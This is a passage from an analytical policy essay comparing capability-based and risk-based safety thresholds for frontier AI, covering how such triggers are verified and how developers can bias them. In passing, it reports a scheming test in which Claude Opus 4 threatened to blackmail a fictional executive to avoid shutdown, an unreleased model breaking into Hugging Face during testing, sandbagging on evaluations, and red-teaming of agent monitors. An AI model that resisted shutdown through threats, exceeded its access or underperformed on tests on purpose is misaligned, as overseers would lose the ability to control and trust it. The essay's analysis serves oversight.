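A capability test informs only one or two of the five steps. If testers measured one step perfectly, four uncertain steps would remain, and the combined error, assuming the errors in each step are independent, would fall from a factor of about 12 to a factor of 9. Better capability tests alone therefore improve a risk estimate only slightly. The analyst also has to know more about attackers, defenses and damage.

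Relative risk is easier to estimate. If the model affects only two of the steps, the other three cancel out when the analyst divides the risk with the model by the risk without it. If the analyst knows the model's effect on each of those two steps to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the ratio is accurate to within a factor of about five. A developer may therefore be able to say that its model roughly doubles a risk without knowing whether the original risk was one in a thousand or one in a million, but it would need to know the original risk to apply an absolute limit.

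### How much of capability's advantage is left

Capability measurements can be too high or too low. Question-and-answer tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice. Testing that fails to draw out a model's full abilities understates what it could do for an expert. Risk estimates carry over these errors when they use the test results, and they add errors about everything outside the AI model. They also tend to be too low when the analyst has overlooked a route to harm, because the total then omits the risk from that route.

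Capability can still be measured with less error than risk. Despite its weaknesses, the laboratory trial narrowed the models' effect on a typical task to a range whose top is about 3.5 times its bottom. In the five-step chain with independent errors, the top of the range is about 136 times the bottom. The comparison is rough because the second range comes from an invented example rather than an experiment, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of numbers.

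Saturated tests have reduced this advantage mainly when developers need to show that a model lacks a capability. A perfect score can't show that a model is safely below a threshold, so developers rely on trends, expert opinion and forecasts, much as they do when estimating risk. Showing that a model has a capability is still easier when success is obvious, as when Astra broke into a hardened browser. It is harder in biology, where nobody should attempt the full demonstration, and hardest for automated research, where Anthropic had to compare its progress with what it would have achieved without AI.

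## What an outsider can verify

When a developer reports a test score or a risk estimate, an outsider might want to check four things, each of which requires more than the last.

| What the outsider checks | What it takes | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test it describes | Logs and raw answers | The summary misreports the data |
| Someone else gets the same result | The same version of the model, the tasks and the tools | The developer has replaced the model |
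| The result means the model has passed the threshold | An agreed reading of the threshold | Experts disagree about what "significantly help" means |
| The stated risk is right | A long record of outcomes, or some substitute for one | The harm has never happened |

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found a simple error. Anthropic had surveyed people who used its model internally, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". Someone who sees only the summary can't detect such a mistake.

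METR found a mistake in the data and also disputed what the survey meant. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

### Two hundred tasks or thirty thousand years

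Suppose a developer reports that its model solved half of 200 tasks. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 7 points either way. An outsider who has the model and the tasks can repeat the test and would almost certainly notice if the true rate were 30%. This calculation assumes the tasks are independent. If they come in 40 groups of five, and the model always solves all or none of a group, the test in effect has only 40 tasks and the margin grows to about 15 points.

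Now suppose the developer claims that its model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The only direct evidence is time that passes without one. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the record must be so long that a model with exactly this risk would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

(1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000 model-years

With 20 comparable models in use, collecting this evidence would take 1,500 years. Developers also release new models every few months, so the collection would have to keep restarting. Even supporting a claim that the risk is 1% per year would take about 300 model-years of evidence.

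A claim that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe is easier to refute than to confirm. If the claim is right, the chance of a catastrophe in the first 100 model-years is only 1%, so a catastrophe in that period would make the claim hard to believe. But the threshold was meant to prevent a catastrophe. If none happens in that period, the record supports only an upper limit of about 3% per year.

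The contrast makes capability tests look slightly better than they are, because the 7-point margin applies only to success on those tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the margin, but it would not show that a model that solves half of them can help a novice build a weapon.

### Reproducible tests of the wrong thing

An outsider may confirm a test result that has little to do with the danger. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary for more reasons when testers evaluate a complete system or a group of agents instead of a single model.

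In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly criticized tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known experiment, models could read the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. The lead author called the experiment a deliberately shocking demonstration. Researchers who build such scenarios remove the harmless options, for instance by adding that the chief executive is on a plane and can't be reached. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment and see the same threat without learning how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

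This objection is correct about what reproduction proves. The laboratory trial described earlier also supports it, since models that beat experts on written virology questions didn't measurably help novices complete the core tasks. But the objection is a poor reason to prefer risk estimates, because they rely on the same test scores.

Critics can also correct a published test. They can add a control, such as the same emails without the planned shutdown, and see whether the threats stop. They can also check whether models with higher scores do better at a more realistic task. A regulator that relies on a capability threshold should ask for a score that others can reproduce and evidence that it predicts performance on more realistic tasks.

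### What can be checked in a risk estimate

Nobody can wait 30,000 model-years, but outsiders can still examine how an analyst arrived at an estimate.

An outside reviewer can start with the structure of a risk report's argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims in its section on misaligned models. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of their behavior. Anthropic concludes from each line that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so a reviewer has to ask whether together they justify "very unlikely".

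How much several lines of evidence together reduce the odds of misalignment depends on whether they are independent. If four independent lines each cut the odds by a factor of three, together they cut them by a factor of 3^4, or 81. But if all four assume that models behave in tests as they do in real use, an error in that assumption could undo most of the reduction. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The seventh claim is that the company has considered enough routes to harm. A reviewer can refute this claim by finding an important route that is missing, but can't prove it.

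An outsider can also check some of the inputs to a risk estimate. In an invented example, a developer estimates the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 by multiplying three numbers: a 20% chance that a serious group tries to misuse the model, a 5% chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 1% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. An outsider could recruit 60 skilled teams to attack the safeguards. If 12 succeed, the second number should be about 20%, which raises the estimate to 1 in 2,500. A government might check the first number against intelligence reports. The third remains a judgment, but readers can now see which part of the estimate depends on it.

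Outsiders have already tested such inputs. METR's *Updates* record that a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In the autumn, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, so a risk estimate that assumed the monitors would catch nearly everything would have needed correction.

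Outsiders could also check a developer's forecasts if it published probabilities for intermediate events, which are much more common than catastrophes, such as a new way around its filters or an agent leaving its test environment. Suppose it gives each of 20 independent events a 10% chance of happening within six months, and eight of them happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of eight or more happening would be less than one in a thousand, so something is wrong with the developer's view of its own systems. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence that its view is right, since a developer can predict filter failures well and still be badly wrong about mass casualties.

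Finally, a second team can make its own estimate, preferably before it sees the first. If the estimates differ a hundredfold, at least one is badly wrong, but agreement doesn't prove them right, because both teams may have the same data and blind spots. METR took a first step toward this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside companies could operate out of control. One team applied its own analysis to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of commenting on each company's analysis.

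### How reviewers audited reactor risk

The nuclear industry shows what an audit of probabilities can achieve. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team used event trees and fault trees to estimate that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Commercial reactors had run for far too few reactor-years to confirm this estimate.

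The commission later asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the panel praised the method as an advance and said it should be used more widely, but found the study so hard to follow that readers struggled to trace a calculation all the way through. It also thought the study dealt poorly with failures that share a cause. Suppose two valves each fail once in 1,000 demands. Both fail once in a million demands if the failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if the same fault always disables both. The estimate for the whole reactor can depend heavily on where between these extremes the analyst places such pairs.

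The panel couldn't say whether the study's estimate of the overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but it wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated". In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A stuck valve had caused a small loss of coolant, and the operators had made it worse. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and the Lewis panel had complained that regulators and researchers weren't giving them enough attention. The ranking of dangers was therefore the study's most useful finding, and reviewers could check and endorse it even though they couldn't verify the total risk.

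This is an encouraging precedent for using risk estimates, but less so for making a safeguard duty depend on one exact number. Rasmussen's team also had failure records for pumps and valves, and a reactor changes little from year to year. AI analysts lack both advantages, so a panel like Lewis's would probably find wider error bands and fewer inputs it could check. It could still require a developer to publish a traceable calculation, and it could reject an estimate whose stated uncertainty was clearly too narrow. Both checks would be worth requiring before any company relies on a risk threshold.

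### What experts wanted in 2024

The largest survey on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), shows strong support for outside verification. Researchers from the OECD, Oxford and GovAI invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean score |
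|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| A lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to apply | 1.23 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to apply | 1.21 |
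| State actors should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 0.89 |
| AI companies should verify it | 0.79 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative, at least as ranges | 0.62 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The statement on external verifiability scored highest of all 98. But the experts didn't say which trigger is easier to verify, and they recognized the problems of measuring risk and capability almost equally (1.23 and 1.21). Those scores measure how widely they agreed that each problem exists, not how serious they thought it was.

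Participants wanted both capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07) to exist. They were neutral (0.00) on whether breaching a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. They mildly agreed (0.83) that a company should pause if its model exceeds a capability threshold and it can't put adequate safeguards in place. The two statements are worded differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that these experts would attach firmer duties to capability thresholds than to risk thresholds.

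Participants from companies were less enthusiastic than others about outside scrutiny. They rated the idea of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold at 0.5, while everyone else rated it at 1.33.

The survey has several weaknesses as evidence. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts, and more than half of all invitees didn't take part. About 160 people answered the first question but only around 113 answered the last, so the scores come from different groups. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have implied to respondents that they are. They also defined a capability threshold as a capability together with adequate safeguards, so respondents who supported capability thresholds were supporting both together. A parallel public consultation had only 45 participants,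 some of whom doubted that anyone could agree on a probability of harm. The survey answers date from before most companies had published a framework.

### Access in late 2026

Outsiders see only what developers agree to show them, aside from audits that some laws require. Since 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements. The institutes can reproduce a capability result and add their own tests, some based on classified knowledge that a company lacks. But in a few weeks with a model, they learn little about the developer's internal safeguards or how its staff use the model.

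METR's reviews examine the reasoning more closely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) also had an unredacted text when it reviewed the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material it received for the March review, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR can use this material to check whether the argument is coherent, but it still depends on Anthropic for most of the facts.

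Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leadership, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to represent the public interest) decides whether the public version leaves out that much. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

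Under the first condition, outside review depends on the developer's own finding that a capability trigger applies. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but only Anthropic's conclusion counts under this rule. The November declaration that Zinner reported was based on expected future models, so people can still dispute whether any existing model meets the condition. The trust can also request a review at any time, although thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't done so for the August report. Outsiders reviewed parts of that report anyway, by agreement. Requiring a review of every report would be safer, because the company couldn't avoid one by judging its own model to be below the threshold.

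### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The arrangements that followed vary widely.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access, announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have the highest tier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and that even METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

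| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk staff, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic may redact narrow categories, and METR may object publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material but not findings merely because they are unfavorable |
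| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots with limits on whom the evaluators may talk to, and none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR will study misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the broad survey it had proposed. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which at least shows readers where information is missing.

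These evaluators could check whether a developer ran its tests honestly and question the people who interpreted the results. Checking whether a capability trigger has been applied correctly requires this kind of access. For a risk trigger, they could also inspect internal incidents and failed safeguards, which are among the few inputs that can be counted. But they couldn't follow a complete risk estimate under an agreement limited to one training run or one set of tests.

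Evaluators also differ in how independent they are of AI companies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

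Even a well-informed and independent evaluator can't always share the evidence behind its findings. Anthropic removed much of the analysis behind METR's estimate of how fast the company's research is accelerating. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show rivals how to go faster. If he is right, the public will have to rely on evaluators' judgment of some of the most important evidence. The best available check on an evaluator would then be a second one with the same access.

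## How developers can manipulate each kind of trigger

A developer whose model crosses a threshold has to pay for safeguards, delay a release or stop training. The same developer usually decides whether the model has crossed it, and the evidence usually leaves room for judgment. When both are true, decisions will lean towards "not crossed" even if nobody lies, because staff who would have to delay a launch will look harder for flaws in an alarming test result than in a reassuring one.

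### How cost affects the decision

Suppose a company's staff think there is a probability q that a model has passed a threshold. Declaring this costs the company C in safeguards and delay. Keeping quiet about a model that really is dangerous costs it L in lawsuits, lost customers and reputation. A company that counts only its own costs will make the declaration when

q × L > C, or q > C ÷ L

Suppose safeguards cost a company $50 million and would prevent a disaster that would cost it $200 million. The company declares that its model has passed the threshold once it is more than 25% sure. If the disaster would cost society as a whole $2 billion, society would want the safeguards once the probability exceeded 2.5%. Now suppose that passing the threshold requires a pause costing $400 million. The company never declares, however sure it is, because the pause would cost it more than the disaster.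 Society would still want the pause once the probability exceeded 20%.

The calculation assumes that safeguards prevent the whole loss. It also ignores that a company may gain from a declaration because it advertises how powerful the model is. Still, it shows that the bias depends on how much the duty costs and would exist under either kind of trigger. A risk threshold may weaken the bias a little, because the developer can choose the cheapest safeguards that bring the estimate below the limit.

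The type of trigger doesn't change who decides, either; it mainly changes how much discretion they have. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the framework itself, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe risks.

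### Lowering a risk estimate

An analyst who wants a lower risk estimate rarely has to fabricate evidence. In the hypothetical case below, the risk threshold allows a release to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the annual probability of a catastrophe. An analyst who makes cautious choices throughout estimates that the release would add 2 points. Each convenient choice lowers that estimate by 30% and is defensible on its own.

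| What the analyst chooses | Cautious choice | Convenient choice | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | All six known routes to harm | Leave out two as too speculative | 1.40 points |
| Experts | Average their estimates | Use the median, which reduces the influence of the most worried expert | 0.98 points |
| Baseline | The tools of 2023 | Rivals' current models | 0.69 points |
| Credit for safeguards | They stop 50% of attempts | They stop 65% of attempts | 0.48 points |

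These choices all lower the estimate, so they don't partly cancel as independent errors would. Together they cut it by about three quarters, and the release passes. Some of them can lower it by far more than 30%. For example, if three experts put a probability at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their average is 3.7% and their median is 1%. The convenient baseline also keeps moving, so it can lower every later estimate through the ratchet described earlier.

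Companies can especially easily exaggerate how much their safeguards reduce risk, because they build the safeguards and know them best. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on this model because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A risk estimate based on the assumption that monitoring was running would have been wrong. Nothing suggests that OpenAI underestimated the model on purpose, but an outsider who sees only a low estimate can't easily tell a mistake from manipulation.

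### Lowering a capability result

A developer can avoid testing a model and so never find that it has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework covers a deployment only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Limiting coverage this way avoids unnecessary work on weak models, but it also lets the company decide which models can trigger any obligations.

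If the company does test, it can make little effort to elicit the model's full capabilities. OpenAI promises to use the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Using weaker settings or scaffolds could lower the score, and readers couldn't tell from the published score alone that this had happened.

Developers can also choose a proxy that makes a model look less dangerous. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. Suppose a model scores 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 20% on the five stages. A developer could report the average, 64%, or argue that an attack requires every stage and report the lowest score, 20%. The lower figure would be misleading if attackers usually fail at one of the stages where the model scores well.

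OpenAI also tracks a danger only if a test can closely measure its potential for severe harm, so a company without a good test has no threshold to cross. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It removed persuasion from the framework because the risk didn't meet its criteria. Both reasons are plausible, but as a result neither danger has a threshold that could trigger safeguards.

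A developer could also train a model to fail the kinds of questions in the test while leaving the ability available to anyone who asks differently, which is harder to excuse. New questions would expose this. If the model gets 30% of 200 familiar questions right and 50% of 200 new ones of the same difficulty, the 20-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A model might also underperform on tests without its developer intending it, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach is to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging, or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

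Finally, staff can reinterpret the threshold after seeing the results. OpenAI sets its cut-off scores beforehand, but its final determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Experts can use that judgment to correct for a bad test, but also to explain away valid results.

Developers have fewer ways to manipulate a capability result than a risk estimate, and an outsider with access to the model can repeat the capability test with better elicitation or new questions. Neither kind of trigger by itself prevents a company from changing the limit when its models get close to it.

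### Thresholds declared as a precaution

Developers have often acted before anyone could prove that a model had passed a threshold, which is evidence against the argument. Anthropic did so for biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for Astra on 7 August 2026. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

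Anthropic's case is weak counter-evidence because Anthropic says it was able to introduce those safeguards "at reasonable costs", and even a company that counts only its own costs would act on a suspicion if acting were cheap. Astra is a better counterexample. OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It described the cost and delay to its research as great. However, it was also responding to the Hugging Face breach.

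That breach may explain part of OpenAI's caution. A second incident soon after the first would have harmed the company far more, and a higher L makes a declaration more attractive. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports OpenAI's position that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Outsiders can't separate the two motives. They also rarely hear when a company decides that a model is below a threshold, so they can't tell from a list of declarations how often companies lean toward not declaring.

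### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic has acknowledged more openly than any other company that thresholds can distort its judgment when crossing them is expensive. It published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy paired capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

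Anthropic hoped the policy would make its own staff build safeguards in time, encourage rivals to adopt similar rules, and give governments a reason to act when a model crossed a threshold. The company considers the first two hopes largely fulfilled. Its staff built better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. The third hope failed partly because models entered what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", where a capability can be neither ruled out nor ruled in.

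The next level would have been much more demanding. GovAI explains that the old ASL-4 security standard called for protecting model weights against theft by states. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls an even higher standard "currently not possible". The old policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't meet the standard for a model's level. This made C in the calculation above very large, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold passed. GovAI lists this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy.

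Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes feeling enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. As an insider, he has reasons to say this, but he had little to gain from admitting the pressure.

Anthropic's commitment to pause always had exceptions. According to GovAI, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate. Many readers still thought the commitment was binding, and GovAI faults the company for not correcting them.

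| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | An implied pause, with an escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| Safeguards for the most capable models | Anthropic's own obligation | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Response to rivals | Start high, and go lower if rivals do less | Start lower, and go higher if rivals do or Anthropic has a clear lead |
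| Automated AI research | At the lower of two thresholds, an "affirmative case" that risks are acceptable | One higher threshold, with no such promise |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |

The change to the research threshold looks most like moving a limit that a model was about to reach. Version 3 removed the lower threshold two weeks after Anthropic decided, with difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet it. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, so the result for Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason. Even so, Anthropic would no longer have to make an affirmative case if a model reached the old threshold. GovAI also found no explanation in the policy for dropping radiological and nuclear risks.

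In return, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports discussed earlier and a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to develop automated attacks on its own systems that find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program combined. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by staff or models. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

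Defenders of the rewrite argue that a company assesses risk more frankly when less depends on the answer. GovAI compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would leave less careful rivals in the lead. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. GovAI disliked the change at first but came to prefer this last option, partly because it had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

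Later events give the defense some support. Anthropic would have found it much harder to declare early, in November, that it had met its research threshold if doing so had required a pause. But it made the declaration only after METR had published its own measurement, even though METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July. Lighter consequences seem to have reduced the reluctance to declare without removing it.

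Critics reply that a report isn't a trigger if it doesn't oblige the company to do anything. GovAI points out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report that finds the risk unacceptable but still justifies a release won't cause the same reaction. A Risk Report also comes out every few months regardless of what the models can do, so no level of risk triggers it. The only fixed consequence of its conclusions is that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report if the company decides to proceed partly because its marginal risk is small.

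Anthropic made honest assessment easier mainly by removing the duties that depended on the result. It kept some triggers, and must still maintain ASL-3 protections for models that pass its chemical and biological thresholds. GovAI suggests less demanding duties that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Duties like these would be light enough to give staff little reason to avoid finding that a model has passed a threshold, but the finding would still have consequences.

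### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's clause about rivals that release dangerous systems has more conditions than Anthropic's old escape clause did. Besides meeting the limits described earlier, on overall risk and on matching the rival's weaker protections, OpenAI must share information showing that its own protections are still stronger.

These conditions still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose a rival's filters stop 60% of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped 61% and still be more protective than the rival, although the share of attempts that get through would rise from 5% to 39%. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

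Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore accept weaker protections for a new model because a rival's model is already dangerous, and the company might never announce this or describe it as an adjustment.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

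In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It didn't announce the rewrite until 18 August 2026, 11 days after its first warning about Astra, and hadn't finished it when it declared that Astra had reached that level.

The changes OpenAI has announced so far would make the rules stricter. OpenAI wants the new framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as deployment. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also said the company was working on a framework to codify such practices.

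A rule triggered by the training run itself would be harder to avoid, because nobody would have to find that a model had passed a threshold. A company could still argue about which runs count as "frontier" or submit poor documentation.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by late November 2026, so outsiders can't yet check whether it changes the Critical thresholds. The duty to halt development at that level is also worth checking, because under the 2025 version OpenAI itself writes the standard it must meet to resume.

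### Remedies

A company could have separate people estimate each step of a risk calculation without seeing the limit or one another's results. In the example above, if independent estimators made the cautious choice at two of the four steps, the estimate would be 0.98 points and the release would fail. For capability tests, one team could write the tasks, a second could try to get the highest possible score, and a third could interpret the result. The company could reward the second team for high scores. Dividing the work this way makes it harder to aim for a particular answer, but employees would still know which answer their employer prefers.

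Outside assessors are less exposed to that pressure, and they make it riskier for a developer to falsely report that a model hasn't passed a threshold, because they may reveal the falsehood. Their independence needs protection too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. The assessors can criticize OpenAI's decision but can't make it, so the company that pays for the safeguards still decides whether they are needed. Assessors would have much more influence if the developer had to apply safeguards whenever they found that a model had passed a threshold.

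Fixing the limit in advance helps only if the company also fixes the tests, the elicitation method, the baseline and the rule for combining experts' estimates. A score above the cut-off could then always trigger the duty, even if experts disagreed, while experts could still declare the threshold passed at a lower score. This would produce more false alarms, which are acceptable for moderate safeguards but might not be for a long pause.

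Rigid rules can also commit a company to the wrong measures. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy may have drawn too much attention to preventing the theft of model weights and too little to ordinary security. A company therefore has to be able to revise its framework, but it could publish every change with its reasons. Stricter limits could apply immediately, and looser ones only to models whose training starts after publication. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have rewritten its policy in February, but the old research threshold would still have applied to Claude Opus 4.6.

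A developer can repeal any part of its voluntary framework, including the rules for changing it. Legal obligations are harder to drop. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025, but its separate document on how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU covers harmful manipulation.

Shared thresholds would reduce the incentive to manipulate triggers, since a company loses less by declaring that it has passed a threshold if its rivals must do the same. According to InfoCom, OpenAI makes this argument for common standards and says that it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable ones. But the perplexity values OpenAI published as a step towards a common measure come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Developers who calculated such values themselves would have a reason to understate their models' capabilities,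 so a shared threshold would require someone else to measure them.

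## Hazard-based and risk-based rules for chemicals and pesticides

Lawmakers who regulate chemicals had to choose between the two kinds of trigger long before AI developers did. Hazard-based rules apply to a substance because of the harm it can do, such as causing cancer, while risk-based rules apply because of the harm it will probably do at the doses people are likely to receive.

Suppose rats show no ill effects from a weedkiller at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Toxicologists usually divide such a dose by at least 100, because people may be more sensitive than rats and some people more sensitive than others. This gives an acceptable daily intake of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. If people take in 0.002 milligrams per kilogram, the weedkiller easily passes a risk-based rule. A hazard-based rule against carcinogens would still prohibit the weedkiller if it can cause cancer,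 regardless of these figures.

### The EU's cut-off criteria

The European Union applies both a hazard test and a risk test to pesticides. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), a company needs approval for its product's active substance, the ingredient that kills the weed or pest. Officials first check the substance for most of the hazards in the table below, known as the "cut-off criteria". If it has one of these hazards and no exception applies, they refuse approval, however low the risk. If it has none, they then assess the risks to people, groundwater and wildlife.

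The categories in the table reflect the strength of the evidence. According to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), category 1A covers known human carcinogens, based on human data, and category 1B covers presumed human carcinogens, based on animal data.

| Hazard | Exception if exposure is negligible | Exception for a serious danger to plant health |
|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations (1A or 1B) | No | No |
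| Causes cancer (1A) | Yes | No |
| Causes cancer (1B) | Yes | Only if there is a safe dose |
| Harms reproduction (1A) | Yes | No |
| Harms reproduction (1B) | Yes | Yes |
| Disrupts hormones | Yes | Yes |
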